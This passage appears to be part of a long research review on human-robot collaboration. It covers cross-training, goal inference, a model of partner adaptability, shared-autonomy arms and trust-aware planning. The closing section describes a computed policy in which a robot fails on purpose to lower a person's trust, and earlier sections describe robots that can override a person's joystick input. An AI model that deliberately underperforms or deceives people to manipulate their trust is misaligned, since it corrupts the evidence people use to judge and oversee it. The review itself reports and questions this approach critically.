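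The reason cross-training worked better is less clear. Shah told MIT News that people who switch roles can adapt to the robot's abilities and learn what it is likely to do, and she credited the better teamwork to this adaptation. That may be part of the reason, but the robots in the two groups also received different information. A person who drills the screw shows the robot the right action, while a person who marks an action as bad only tells the robot that it was wrong. Some robots had not learned their partner's preference by the end of training, which left people waiting or confused.

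To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group, in which people demonstrated the drilling but never saw the robot do their own job. Cross-training also took slightly longer, but the researchers could not say by how much because participants kept interrupting the training to talk to them.

Nikolaidis and Shah present cross-training as mutual adaptation, but *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* later classified it as adaptation by the robot. In that account, the person leads, the robot assists, and the robot's reward function is supposed to equal the person's. This classification is fair because the algorithm gives the robot no way to insist on a better plan. A later table-carrying study compared cross-training with a method that let the robot do so.

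### Trust without a stronger sense of agreement

The survey also asked participants whether they and Abbie "were working towards mutually agreed upon goals", and the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The paper gives this result one sentence, but it deserves more attention because, on the same five-point scale, the groups differed by more than a point on trust and on whether Abbie understood them.

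The paper gives no scores for this question, so the result has several possible explanations. Both groups may have agreed strongly because the experimenters had already set the goal of three drilled screws. Or both may have agreed only weakly because people felt that a robot copying their preferences had not agreed to anything. A study of 36 people can also miss a moderate difference. The experiment is good evidence that cross-training helps a robot do what its partner wants, but it gives no evidence that cross-training makes people feel they share goals with the robot.

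The entropy rate cannot fill this gap because it depends on how probable the person's actions are, not on the reasons for them. A newcomer who always pushes the table the wrong way is perfectly predictable, so the entropy rate is zero even though the table does not move.

Two people might place the screws in the order A, B, C for different reasons, one because A is the closest and the other to keep their hand clear of the drill. At the other end of the bench, the first person would reverse the order, but the second might not. The robot would learn the same probabilities for both because it has no information about their reasons. Some other robots try to infer people's reasons through dialogue.

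Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, in *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, went back to six participants from the experiment who had changed strategy or whose trials showed some other inconsistency. Four of them show what entropy picks up and what it misses:

- One person practised the order C-B-A, then used A-B-C with the real robot without realising it. Entropy rose sharply.
- Another changed the order on purpose in the third round, to see how the system would respond to two preferences. Entropy rose here too.
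- A third person was consistent throughout, but their robot learned to drill only the first screw on time and then waited for the rest. Entropy still fell in every round, though less steeply than when a robot learned the whole preference.
- A fourth changed the order in the second round, and entropy hardly moved. The robot had not yet learned to drill on time, so the team never reached most of the states that the calculation covers. With the real robot, this person waited for it to drill, then gave up and placed all the screws.

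Six people are too few for a statistical test, but the third case shows that entropy can fall while the robot still fails to do what its partner wants.

Entropy is more useful as a warning. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a robot could slow down or keep further away when its uncertainty suddenly rises, which is sensible whatever the person's reasons for acting unexpectedly. A journal version of the work, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training*, also proposes using entropy to assess human errors. This is harder to justify, because someone who departs from the usual order may have noticed a problem that the robot has not detected.

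Similarity comes closer to measuring agreement because it depends on what the person wants the robot to do. But participants said what they wanted after training, so a high score could mean either that the robot had learned their plan or that they had got used to the robot's.

### Learning what type of partner a person is

Cross-training builds a new model for each person, which can take many tedious rounds on a complicated task. In his MIT thesis, *Computational formulation, modeling and evaluation of human-robot team training techniques* (2014), Nikolaidis also found that the learned policies were not robust to changes in people's behaviour after training. If someone places the screws in a new order, the robot can end up in states for which it never learned what that person wanted.

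People doing the same job tend to use only a few strategies, however, so a robot can learn these in advance and work out which one a new partner prefers. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues did this with 54 demonstrations from the 18 people mentioned earlier:

1. The software sorts the demonstrations into types. Each type has a table of probabilities for which action follows which. The tables start out random. The software assigns every demonstration to the table that makes it most probable, recalculates the tables, and repeats this until the assignments stop changing. It tries different numbers of types, with a penalty for adding more.
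2. For each type, it uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would produce similar behaviour.
3. The robot treats a new partner's type as a hidden fact in a partially observable decision process and updates its belief as it watches them. If it starts at 50–50 between two types and sees a movement that is twice as likely from one of them, its belief in that type rises to two-thirds.

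The software found two types of people. One preferred the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and the other preferred to alternate placing and drilling. When the researchers left each person out of the training data in turn and predicted their type, the predictions matched a human expert's label 96.5 per cent of the time. They then simulated people who placed more and more screws at random. The cross-trained robot's score fell as behaviour became less familiar, but the type-based robot's score did not.

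The expert called the two types "safe" and "efficient". These are guesses about motives, since the data contain only sequences of actions.

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tried the method on a new task. A robot held a box at an angle while the participant, standing in each of four positions, brushed one of its sides as if refinishing the surface. The software had already found four types in demonstrations from 15 other people. Each participant worked with a robot that used these learned types, one that used reward functions handwritten by an expert, and one that the participant commanded by voice.

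The researchers recruited 36 people, but the survey results cover 30. Two people left a page blank, and the researchers removed four more at random to keep the groups equal. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used the learned types than when they had to command it. They also found the robot with the learned types more responsive than the one with the expert's reward functions.

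The learned types did not save a significant amount of time overall. The task took an average of 102.8 seconds with them, 107.4 with voice commands and 111.4 with the expert's version. Voice commands were faster from the far left, where a few simple movements were enough, and the learned types were faster from two positions where people struggled to work out how the box should move. Completion times varied much less with the learned types than with voice commands, which would help a factory plan its work. Several people still preferred to be in control, and those who gave commands quickly tended to like giving them more.

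A robot that relies on types can recognise only the types in its data, so it will treat an unusual partner as one of those types. The researchers suggest starting with a type and then refining it for the individual, which would recover some of the personal model that cross-training builds, with fewer rounds of practice.

### When both partners learn at once

In co-learning, the person and the robot keep learning about the task and each other as they work. This is harder than learning from a fixed set of demonstrations, because each partner's behaviour may change while the other is getting used to it.

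In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a person and a real robot played a ball-and-maze game that they could solve only by working together, and they succeeded consistently after less than an hour of training. When people later played with a different learned policy, their performance depended on how similar it was to the one they had trained with, so they had evidently learned how to play with a particular robot as well as how to play the game.

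Understanding a robot better does not necessarily improve the team's results. In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025) had 45 people search for earthquake victims with a simulated robot. One group learned from experience alone. The other also got learning activities, such as explanations of why a particular action was needed and prompts to reflect on what had gone wrong. In the second group, 18 of 23 people learned to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with 8 of 22 in the first. But they did not rate the collaboration as more fluent, and their teams did not perform better. Many participants found the task fairly simple and felt little time pressure, so better understanding may have had little room to improve results.

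*Enabling Embodied Human-Robot Co-Learning* (Van Zoelen, Veldman-Loopik and colleagues, 2024) sets out five requirements for co-learning: a shared goal, a similar pace of learning, dependence on each other, a robot that can keep adapting, and partners who can observe and understand each other. The researchers tested these with six master's students, who each spent 40 minutes learning to take an object from a robot hand while tracking an asteroid on a screen. The robot chose when to approach, which way to turn its hand and how far to open it. Both partners received the same score after every attempt so that they would share a goal.

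The paper's discussion names two pairs that met all five requirements, although its abstract counts three. In one pair that fell short, Participant A cared more about training the robot than about succeeding, and never accepted the object unless the robot let go of it. The pair still converged completely on one strategy, in which the robot let go and relied on the person to catch the object. Participant A rated the collaboration as quite fluent, although the team's success rate was low.

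Participant D at first tried to succeed, then realised that the robot was learning by trial and error. In the last session, the robot was still learning from the shared score, so the participant started failing on purpose to teach it a different handover, and the success rate dropped.

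## How does a robot work out whether its partner will change plans?

A robot can estimate its partner's goal from how they move, but to estimate whether they will change plans, it has to disagree with them and see how they respond. In an online version of the table task, a robot that did this got more people to adopt its designers' preferred plan than cross-training did, and people trusted it more than a robot that never gave way. But people who had seen the robot give way once tended to expect it to do so again, so their willingness to switch depended partly on how the robot had behaved earlier.

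### Inferring a goal from movement

When a person and a robot lay a table together, the person might walk towards a shelf that holds both plates and bowls. The robot should then fetch whichever the person is not about to pick up. People seldom say which they will take, so the robot has to estimate their goal from the path they take. Roboticists call this goal inference.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a robot that does this with Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence:

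P(g | h₀…hₜ₊₁) ∝ P(hₜ₊₁ | g, hₜ) × P(g | h₀…hₜ)

Here g is a possible goal and hₜ is the person's position at step t. The last term is the probability the robot gave to g before the latest movement. The middle term is how likely that movement would be if the person were heading for g. The robot multiplies the two for every goal, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

To fill in the middle term, the robot needs a model of how people move when they have a goal. Liu and colleagues assumed that people mostly head towards it but sometimes stray:

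P(hₜ₊₁ | g, hₜ) ∝ exp(β V_g(hₜ₊₁))

V_g is a score that rises as the person gets closer to the goal, and β sets how reliably the person chooses moves that raise it. If β is 0, every move is equally likely whatever the goal, so watching the person gives no information about their goal. If β is very large, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the best move, so a single step away from a goal is strong evidence against it.

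Suppose someone going for the plates is three times as likely to step left as someone going for the bowls. If the robot starts at 50–50, one step to the left raises the probability of plates to 75 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent. The robot then treats the most probable goal as the person's next job and recalculates who should do everything else. It repeats this as the person moves.

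In the experiment, 196 people played an online game in which they and a simulated robot had to complete five or six jobs at different points on a screen. Either partner could do some of the jobs alone, while others needed both partners at once. Each participant worked with three robots:

- The fixed robot kept to its original plan unless the plan became impossible.
- The reactive robot made a new plan each time the person reached a goal.
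- The predictive robot made a new plan while the person was still on the way.

For half the participants, the predictive robot had to infer the goal from movement. For the other half, the software gave the robot the participant's choice.

The robot that inferred goals was wrong about 27 per cent of the time. Teams still finished a round 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the reactive robot, which was 0.52 seconds faster than the fixed one. Robots that knew the goal were only 0.34 seconds faster than those that had to infer it. Participants also rated the inferring robot 0.91 points higher than the reactive one on a seven-point scale, averaged over questions about trust, fluency and similar qualities.

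Wrong guesses probably did so little harm because the robot kept recalculating and could drop a mistaken plan within a few steps. A wrong guess in the game also wasted only a moment, whereas a real robot arm might reach for the same plate as the person. Participants clicked on a goal and the software moved their avatar along a preset curve, so the experiment did not test inference from people's own movements. The researchers chose the curve so that the robot would sometimes be wrong.

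People also change their minds halfway through a job. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Changed My Mind* that most work on goal inference assumes they don't. Their robot helps a cook who may be making any of 30 recipes. It keeps several lists of the cook's past actions, each of which fits some recipe. If adding a new action leaves no list that fits a recipe, the robot concludes that the cook has switched. It then works out which earlier steps still matter, favoring steps common to many recipes, such as chopping fruit, over those found in only a few.

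The robot also chooses its own tasks so that the cook's next move will help show which recipe the cook is following. It does the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the cook with steps that only a few recipes need. Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible switches from one recipe to another and found that this approach identified the new recipe sooner than one based only on watching the cook. They also ran a much smaller test on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook. The robot detected a switch from a smoothie to a parfait when the cook put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender.

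The simulated cooks changed recipes at random, not in response to the robot. But at the table, HERB has to predict how the newcomer will respond to HERB. It can tell from one push that the newcomer is turning the table towards the room, but not whether they will keep pushing that way once they notice that HERB is pushing the other way.

### A model of a partner who may switch

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model to predict whether a person will change plans. At each step in the model, the person follows a mode μ_H and sees the robot follow a mode μ_R. If the two differ, the person switches to μ_R at the next step with probability α, their adaptability, and otherwise stays with μ_H.

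The model also allows a small probability, ε, that the person does something else. When that happens, the robot does not update its estimate of α for that step.

"Bounded memory" means that the person takes only the recent past into account. The idea draws on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people often lack the time and mental capacity for perfectly rational decisions. The model therefore assumes that someone turning a table considers only the last k steps, rather than everything that has happened since they picked it up. It takes each partner's mode to be the one they followed most often during those steps.

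Having the robot remember more steps (a larger k) is more realistic up to a point, but it requires more computation. With two partners and two modes, each remembered step can have gone four ways, so there are 4 possible histories when k is 1, 64 when k is 3 and more than a million when k is 10. A long memory also makes the robot slower to respond when the person changes.

The designers have to supply the modes. For turning a table or passing in a corridor, they can write them down, since each task has only two options. For more complicated tasks, Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest grouping recorded demonstrations, as in their earlier work on types of partner, or using a planner that predicts efficient routes to each goal. The basic model also assumes that one action is enough to reveal a mode. A clockwise push is enough, but many first steps in cooking would fit several recipes.

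The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of α and updates it after seeing what the person does:

b′(α) = η × P(a_H | α) × b(α)

In this simplified form, b is the robot's belief before the person's action, b′ is its belief afterwards, and η rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The middle term is α if the person switched and 1 − α if they refused. A person's α stays the same throughout the task, and only the robot's estimate of it changes.

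The robot first gets evidence of whether the person will change plans from the person's second push. A clash on the first push does not change the robot's estimate, because the person has not yet seen what the robot is doing and so cannot have refused to follow it.

To plan the table task with this belief, Nikolaidis and colleagues used five values of α and 734 combinations of table angle and recent modes, for a total of 3,670 states. This is too many to solve exactly in practice, so they used an approximate method.

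### What one refusal changes

Suppose α can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the robot starts by treating all five values as equally likely. The person sees the robot push clockwise but pushes counter-clockwise anyway.

Someone with an α of 0 would certainly have refused. Someone with an α of 0.25 would have refused three times out of four, and someone with an α of 1 would never have refused. Multiplying each starting probability of 0.2 by the chance of a refusal gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 0.5, so the robot doubles them all to make the total 1.

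| Value of α | Before | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The robot estimates the chance that the person will switch at the next step by taking the mean of its belief about the person's willingness to switch. One refusal lowers this estimate from 0.5 to 0.25, while a switch would have raised it to 0.75.

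Now suppose the robot's plan is worth 10, the person's plan is worth 7, and each delay multiplies the value by 0.9. If the robot gives way at once, it gets 7. If it insists for one more step and then gives way if necessary, it can expect:

0.9 × (chance of a switch × 10 + chance of a refusal × 7)

Before the refusal, this comes to 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7), or 7.65, so the robot insists. After the refusal, it is 0.9 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 7), or 6.975. That is just under 7, so the robot gives way.

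With these numbers, insisting is worthwhile only if the chance that the partner will switch is above about 26 per cent. The decision also depends heavily on the penalty for delay. If the penalty were 5 per cent per delay instead of 10, the robot would keep insisting until the third refusal.

The robot has to keep updating its estimate of how likely its partner is to switch plans. If its designers fixed that chance at 0.5, the robot would rate insisting as highly after the tenth refusal as after the first, and with a stubborn partner the table would stay stuck.

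In a longer job, the planner may even have the robot disagree with a person who is already doing the right thing. Nikolaidis and colleagues give the example of moving a table out of a room and then through a narrow corridor. If a disagreement would do little harm in the room but a lot in the corridor, the robot might provoke one early to find out whether its partner will change plans. In the experiments, though, the robot disagreed only to get the better outcome.

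### When one step of memory is too short

The researchers first tried the model with k set to 1 in a pilot study of 30 people. Most were happy with the robot, but some disliked it strongly. In 23 per cent of cases, the two partners got stuck, like pedestrians who keep stepping aside in the same direction.

The trouble arose when both partners gave way at once. Suppose the person pushes counter-clockwise twice while the robot pushes clockwise. The robot infers that the person is unlikely to switch, so it switches to counter-clockwise. The person switches to clockwise at the same moment, so they still push in opposite directions. The person then goes back to counter-clockwise.

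With a memory of one step, the software compares this move only with the step before, when the robot was pushing counter-clockwise. It therefore counts the person as having followed the robot. The estimate of α rises, and the robot goes back to pushing clockwise, again working against a person who has just returned to their original plan.

With a memory of three steps, the software also takes the earlier pushes into account. The person has mostly pushed counter-clockwise and the robot has mostly pushed clockwise, so it treats the person's latest move as a refusal, and the robot gives way. The researchers used this memory length (k = 3) in the main experiments.

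### The table-carrying experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the model online with 69 people. Participants clicked a button to choose which direction to turn a table. If HERB had chosen the same direction, they watched a video of the table turning. Otherwise, the table didn't move, and they saw a message that they had tried to turn it in a different direction from the robot.

One group worked with a robot that always pushed towards the door-facing finish, so they could complete the task only by going along with it. A second group worked with the adaptive robot, and a third cross-trained with the robot, swapping roles once.

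With the adaptive robot, 13 of 23 people (57 per cent) ended up choosing the door-facing finish, compared with 6 of 23 (26 per cent) after cross-training (p = 0.036). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods had the same effect. If one fewer person had switched with the adaptive robot, the p-value would have been about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

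The comparison also favours the adaptive robot by design. Cross-training is supposed to teach the robot what the person wants, so a low rate of switching is partly a sign that it worked. The more informative result is that the adaptive robot changed more people's plans without losing their trust. On a five-point scale, people rated it no more than half a point below the cross-trained robot for trustworthiness, sensible actions and good collaboration, a margin the researchers had chosen as small enough to ignore.

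People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). The two groups did not differ in how they rated their satisfaction or their collaboration with the robot. The researchers suggest that a few minutes of clicking may be too little to affect satisfaction.

The analysis excluded everyone who already preferred the door-facing finish, because those people had no plan to change. The researchers had also used the hint about the table's starting angle to nudge people towards the worse choice. The 57 per cent is therefore the share who switched among people who started with the worse plan, perhaps without caring much about it. It does not measure how many of all users would finish with the better plan. The study also does not show how people would react to feeling a heavy table pull against them.

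Participants' comments help explain the trust ratings. Among people who would not switch, some who had the insisting robot called it "stubborn", while some who had the adaptive robot thought it had understood which way they wanted to go. People who did switch often made up a reason for the robot's behaviour. One thought there was no room to turn the other way, and another thought the robot could not move backwards.

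A few participants guessed that the robot wanted to face the door. But people could change direction without knowing about the sensor, so a successful switch is poor evidence of a shared mental model. Someone who thinks HERB cannot move backwards may make the wrong prediction in a different room.

### Whether people stay flexible

If α measures a stable trait, a robot could learn it once for each person and reuse it. The researchers also hoped that people would become more flexible over time. If a robot gives way to people who refuse to change plans, they should come to trust it more and might follow it next time.

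They tested this with 43 people, who did the online table task four times. After the second time, the software reset its estimate of α, so the robot began pushing for the door-facing finish again.

People who trusted the robot more at the start, and people who were less confident in their own ability, were more likely to switch in the first half. Trust also rose among those who refused to switch, as the researchers had hoped, but only 3 of those 23 people (13 per cent) switched in the second half. Everyone who had followed the robot in the first half continued to do so. Overall, the share finishing the robot's way rose from 47 to 53 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

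The people who refused had also become more confident. They had insisted on their own plan, the robot had helped them carry it out, and the task had ended successfully, so they could not have learned from the experience that their plan was the worse one. By giving way, the robot kept its standing with these people but also showed them that they could ignore it.

The next study tested whether flexibility carries over to a different task. After the table task, 58 people met HERB in a simulated hallway, where the two had to pass on opposite sides. The robot always favoured the side the person had chosen, which guaranteed a conflict. In the hallway, 79 per cent of the people who had refused to switch during the table task refused again, while only 50 per cent of those who had switched did so again.

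Behaviour at the table predicted behaviour in the hallway to a statistically significant degree, but it explained only 11.9 per cent of the variance. A model based on the table task correctly predicted what 62.5 per cent of people did in the hallway. Since the people who had switched at the table split evenly in the hallway, a robot would have done about as well by guessing that nobody would switch.

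The reasons participants gave suggest why the link was so weak. Many of those who refused both times had learned while turning the table that the robot would back down. One wrote, "I knew from the table-turning task that HERB would eventually figure it out". People who had switched at the table had never seen the robot give way. Of those who switched at the table but not in the hallway, 29 per cent mentioned the social rule that people should walk on the right.

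This result fits poorly with the model, which treats α as a fixed property of the person and assumes that people remember only a few steps. These participants remembered an entire earlier task, and their willingness to switch depended on how willing they thought the robot was. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed this relationship, that people adapt less when they expect the robot to adapt more, but left it for others to test.

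*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), a more recent driving study, found a similar pattern. Thirty people drove in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person went through 20 merges in a row with each of three versions of the car. When the car was predictable and accommodating, drivers increasingly took advantage of it by pressing ahead.

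A deliberately unpredictable version got drivers to yield more, but its median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable car. Mun and colleagues found that a third version, which switched between the two styles depending on how recent merges had gone, got drivers to yield about as much as the unpredictable car and earned a median trust rating of 3. A robot that meets the same people every day therefore has to consider what they will learn from today's concession, which a three-step memory leaves out.

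### Asking as well as pushing

So far the robot has communicated only by pushing. In another online version of the table task, Nikolaidis and colleagues let HERB speak and added a second hidden number, compliance (c), which is the probability that a person follows a spoken command. The robot estimated c and α separately, because someone who ignores a push might still follow a spoken command.

Every participant switched to the better plan when the robot could say "Let's rotate the table clockwise", compared with 60 per cent when it could only push. The latter figure was close to the 57 per cent in the earlier study. Trust was comparable in the two groups. The researchers also tried an explanation in place of the command, with HERB telling people "I think I know the best way of doing the task". Fewer people switched after hearing this than after the command, since many doubted the claim and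 had no way to check it.

The successful command gave no reason. It got everyone to turn the table the right way but did not teach them that HERB needs to see the door. A more specific explanation might have done both, though the study did not test one.

People can also reveal their willingness to help through what they say. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe MICoBot, a physical robot that negotiates with a person over who should do each step of a household job. A language model uses their conversation to estimate the probability that the person will agree to the robot's next request.

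In one trial, the person refused twice in a row, and MICoBot's estimate of the probability that they would agree to a request fell to 0.05. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 0.8. The planner divides the penalty for asking the person by this probability. At 0.05, the penalty is 20 times what it would be for someone certain to agree, so the robot does more of the work itself where it can.

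Unlike α in the table task, this estimate allows for changes in a person's willingness during the job. It was also fairly accurate. Across 33 estimates, it differed by an average of 0.11 from the share of requests the person had accepted so far.

In trials with 18 participants, MICoBot completed 78 per cent of its jobs, compared with 28 per cent for a robot whose plans came from a language model alone. MICoBot's estimate of the person's willingness to help probably explains little of that gap. Accounting for the robot's own limits seems to have helped much more. The other robot often failed because it assigned itself steps it could not perform. In simulations, Yu and colleagues found that removing the willingness estimate lowered MICoBot's success rate only from 63.75 to 62.5 per cent.

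### Flexibility and values

The robot in the table task learns how likely a person is to switch plans but not what that person values, because the designers fix the reward function in advance. In the worked example, a refusal lowers the estimate of α from 0.5 to 0.25, but the robot's plan is still worth 10 and the person's 7.

A cross-trained robot tries to adopt the person's reward function, whereas a mutually adaptive robot maximises its own, as *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* makes explicit. The person's behaviour affects which plan the robot can carry out, but it doesn't change which plan the robot scores higher.

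Two people may refuse to turn the table clockwise for different reasons. One has a bad shoulder, and the other turned it the opposite way last time and sees no reason to change. After one refusal, the robot has the same belief about both. It gives way to both, but only because a counter-clockwise finish worth 7 now is better than a small chance of a clockwise finish worth 10 later. If the designers had valued the counter-clockwise finish at 2, the robot would keep pushing clockwise against the person with the bad shoulder until the eighth refusal.

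A person who switches may be equally hard to interpret, because they might agree that the robot's plan is better or just want to finish. The model estimates a higher α in both cases. It also assumes that anyone who adapts will copy the robot's plan, although people sometimes respond to a robot in other ways.

These limits matter less when the designers know which plan is better. Nikolaidis and colleagues see the method as suited to jobs such as aircraft assembly, where the goal and tolerances are fixed in advance but mechanics can choose the order of the steps. They also suggest a hybrid robot that would learn a person's reward function, as in cross-training, while still guiding them towards a better plan. Such a robot would have to decide whether a refusal was evidence about the person's flexibility or about the plan's value, since a push in the opposite direction could be either.

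## Why should a robot give way when it could override the person?

A robot carrying a table with a person has to take that person into account, because the table does not move while they disagree. A robot arm that someone steers with a joystick can go wherever its software sends it, so its designers have to give it a reason to yield. One group penalized the robot for disagreeing with the person, and another had it plan around the person's trust. Both methods raised scores in experiments, but under either one, a high enough score can still outweigh any choice the person makes.

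### How the joystick drops out of the calculation

Suppose someone is steering a robot arm towards the left of two bottles, but the designers have scored the right one higher, perhaps because the left one is too heavy for the arm. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* explains why a robot that optimized only for the task score would ignore this person.

In the table task, a robot whose partner never yields scores more by following the partner than by keeping to its own plan, so it gives way without being programmed to be considerate.

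Only the robot's actions move the arm, and the joystick just sends the software a signal. If the right bottle is worth 11 and the left one 10, the robot gets 11 for going right whether the person pushes left, pushes right or lets go. Better goal inference would not help, because the score does not include what the person wants. The robot would go right even if it were certain that the person wanted the left bottle.

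### Putting a price on disagreement

As a remedy, the researchers subtracted a penalty, C, from the robot's score at each step before the arm reaches a bottle if the robot is heading for a different goal from the person's.

The robot cannot observe the person's goal or their adaptability (α), so it keeps probabilities over both. It has to estimate them together because joystick movements are ambiguous. A push straight ahead fits either bottle, and people overshoot and correct themselves. If the person keeps pushing left after the arm has clearly moved right, the robot raises the probability that they want the left bottle and lowers its estimate of α.

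In the experiment, the right bottle was worth 11 points, the left bottle was worth 10, and C was −0.32. Suppose the arm is six moves from either bottle, the robot already knows the person's goal and α, each move makes its direction obvious, and later rewards count in full. Going right earns the robot 1 point more than going left, but it loses 0.32 points for every move it makes to the right while the person still wants the left bottle. With someone who never switches, it would lose 6 × 0.32, or 1.92 points, so it goes left.

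| Adaptability (α) | Average moves in disagreement | Cost if C = −0.1 | Cost if C = −0.32 | Cost if C = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.60 | 1.92 | 9.00 |
| 0.25 | 3.29 | 0.33 | 1.05 | 4.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.95 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.50 |

The robot gives way wherever the penalty for overriding is more than 1 point. With a C of −0.1 it overrides everyone, and with −1.5 it gives way to everyone, including people who would have switched after a single move. Its behaviour depends on the person only at the middle value, −0.32. The difference in value between the bottles matters just as much. If the right bottle were worth 15, overriding would gain the robot 5 points, and at −0.32 it would override even the person who never switches.

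Whether the robot should give way also depends on how many moves are left. With three left, overriding that same person loses the robot 0.96 points, slightly less than the one point it gains. Something similar happened in the researchers' simulations, where some stubborn simulated users began by pushing straight ahead. By the time the robot had inferred that they would not switch, it was already close to the higher-scoring bottle and carried on.

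The penalty is also smaller when the person can't see the disagreement in the robot's movement. The software multiplies C by the probability that the person, judging from the arm's recent moves, would think it was heading for the other bottle. The penalty is the full 0.32 for a move that plainly goes right and 0.16 for a move straight ahead, which fits both bottles equally.

### The assistive-arm experiment

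The researchers tested the method with 51 people, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing two bottles from a table. Each person first said which bottle they wanted the arm to take, and the researchers then gave the other bottle the higher score. Each person did the task three times with a robot that always insisted on the higher-scoring bottle (no adaptation), only followed the person (one-way adaptation) or used the penalty (mutual adaptation).

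With the mutually adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people steered to the higher-scoring bottle on their last attempt, and 12 did so at least once. With the one-way robot, 15 of 17 people kept their original choice throughout. Average scores were highest with no adaptation, lower with mutual adaptation and lowest with one-way adaptation, and both gaps were statistically significant.

People rated their trust in the mutually adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than for the robot that never adapted. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the mutually adaptive robot and the one-way robot, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

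The trust result has a possible flaw. The researchers told people in the two adaptive groups that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they report no such warning for the group whose robot always ignored the joystick. Some of that group's distrust may have come from surprise that the controls did not work.

The performance result also needs careful interpretation, because the "better" bottle was whichever one the person had not picked. The score measures how often the arm ended up where the designers wanted it, so the robot that ignored everyone's choice was guaranteed a perfect score. Switching bottles made no difference to the people in the experiment, though it would help someone in a kitchen where the left bottle really would slip.

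### Planning with trust as a hidden quantity

The researchers added the penalty because people whose robot keeps overruling them may lose trust in it and stop using it. But the penalty, C, is a fixed number, while trust goes up and down. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had the robot estimate the person's trust. They modelled trust as a hidden number from 1 to 7, which the robot infers from the person's behaviour and can change through its own actions.

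Their robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can let it continue or step in and take the object. The rewards make some objects much riskier than others:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After each object, the model updates trust according to what happened:

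new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

The numbers a and b differ for each outcome, such as "succeeded with a bottle" or "dropped the glass". Chen and colleagues estimated them from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after every object. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and failures lowered it more when trust was high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed the same or fell slightly.

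The model then turns trust into p, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed with the next object. The expected reward for letting it try is

V = p × (reward for success) + (1 − p) × (reward for failure)

and the probability that the person lets it try is 1/(1 + e^−V). Suppose p is 0.6 for every object. For a bottle, V is 0.6, and the person lets the robot continue about 65 per cent of the time. For the glass, V is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9, or −1.8, and the figure falls to 14 per cent. The robot therefore does better to start with the bottles and leave the glass until it has built up some trust.

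Chen and colleagues compared this robot with one that ignored trust and went straight for the glass. They tested 201 people online and 20 in person, using a robot that never dropped anything. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly higher in both settings. People stepped in to save the glass 31 per cent less often online and 71 per cent less often in person.

However, average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two robots. The trust-planning robot seems to have done better because it reached for the glass at a better moment. The model that included trust also fitted people's choices only slightly better than a model without it, even though it had more adjustable parameters.

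### Why the most trusted robot can be a worse teammate

Now suppose the robot drops the glass nine times out of ten. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9, or −7.8 on average, while having the person take the glass is worth 0. The team needs the person to step in, but the more the person trusts the robot, the less likely they are to do so.

Chen and colleagues calculated what the robot should do in this case if it could also fail on purpose. They cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3, which reduced the loss from failing. The robot starts with the can, as a test. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the robot can go on to the glass. If the person lets it continue, the robot infers that they trust it too much and deliberately fails with the bottles to make them wary before it reaches for the glass.

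A robot that maximised trust would start with the glass, because people are most likely to stop it at the beginning, and a failure does the least damage before trust has built up. In 10,000 simulated runs of each policy, the trust-maximising robot averaged −1.65 and the performance-maximising one −1.36.

No participant in these experiments interacted with the robot that fails on purpose. The model also assumes that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, which might not stay true for long. Anyone who learned that the robot had dropped bottles deliberately would have good reason to stop treating its mistakes as evidence of its ability. Chen and colleagues chose deliberate failure because their robot arm could not speak, and a robot that could tell people "I usually drop glasses" would not need to fail on purpose.

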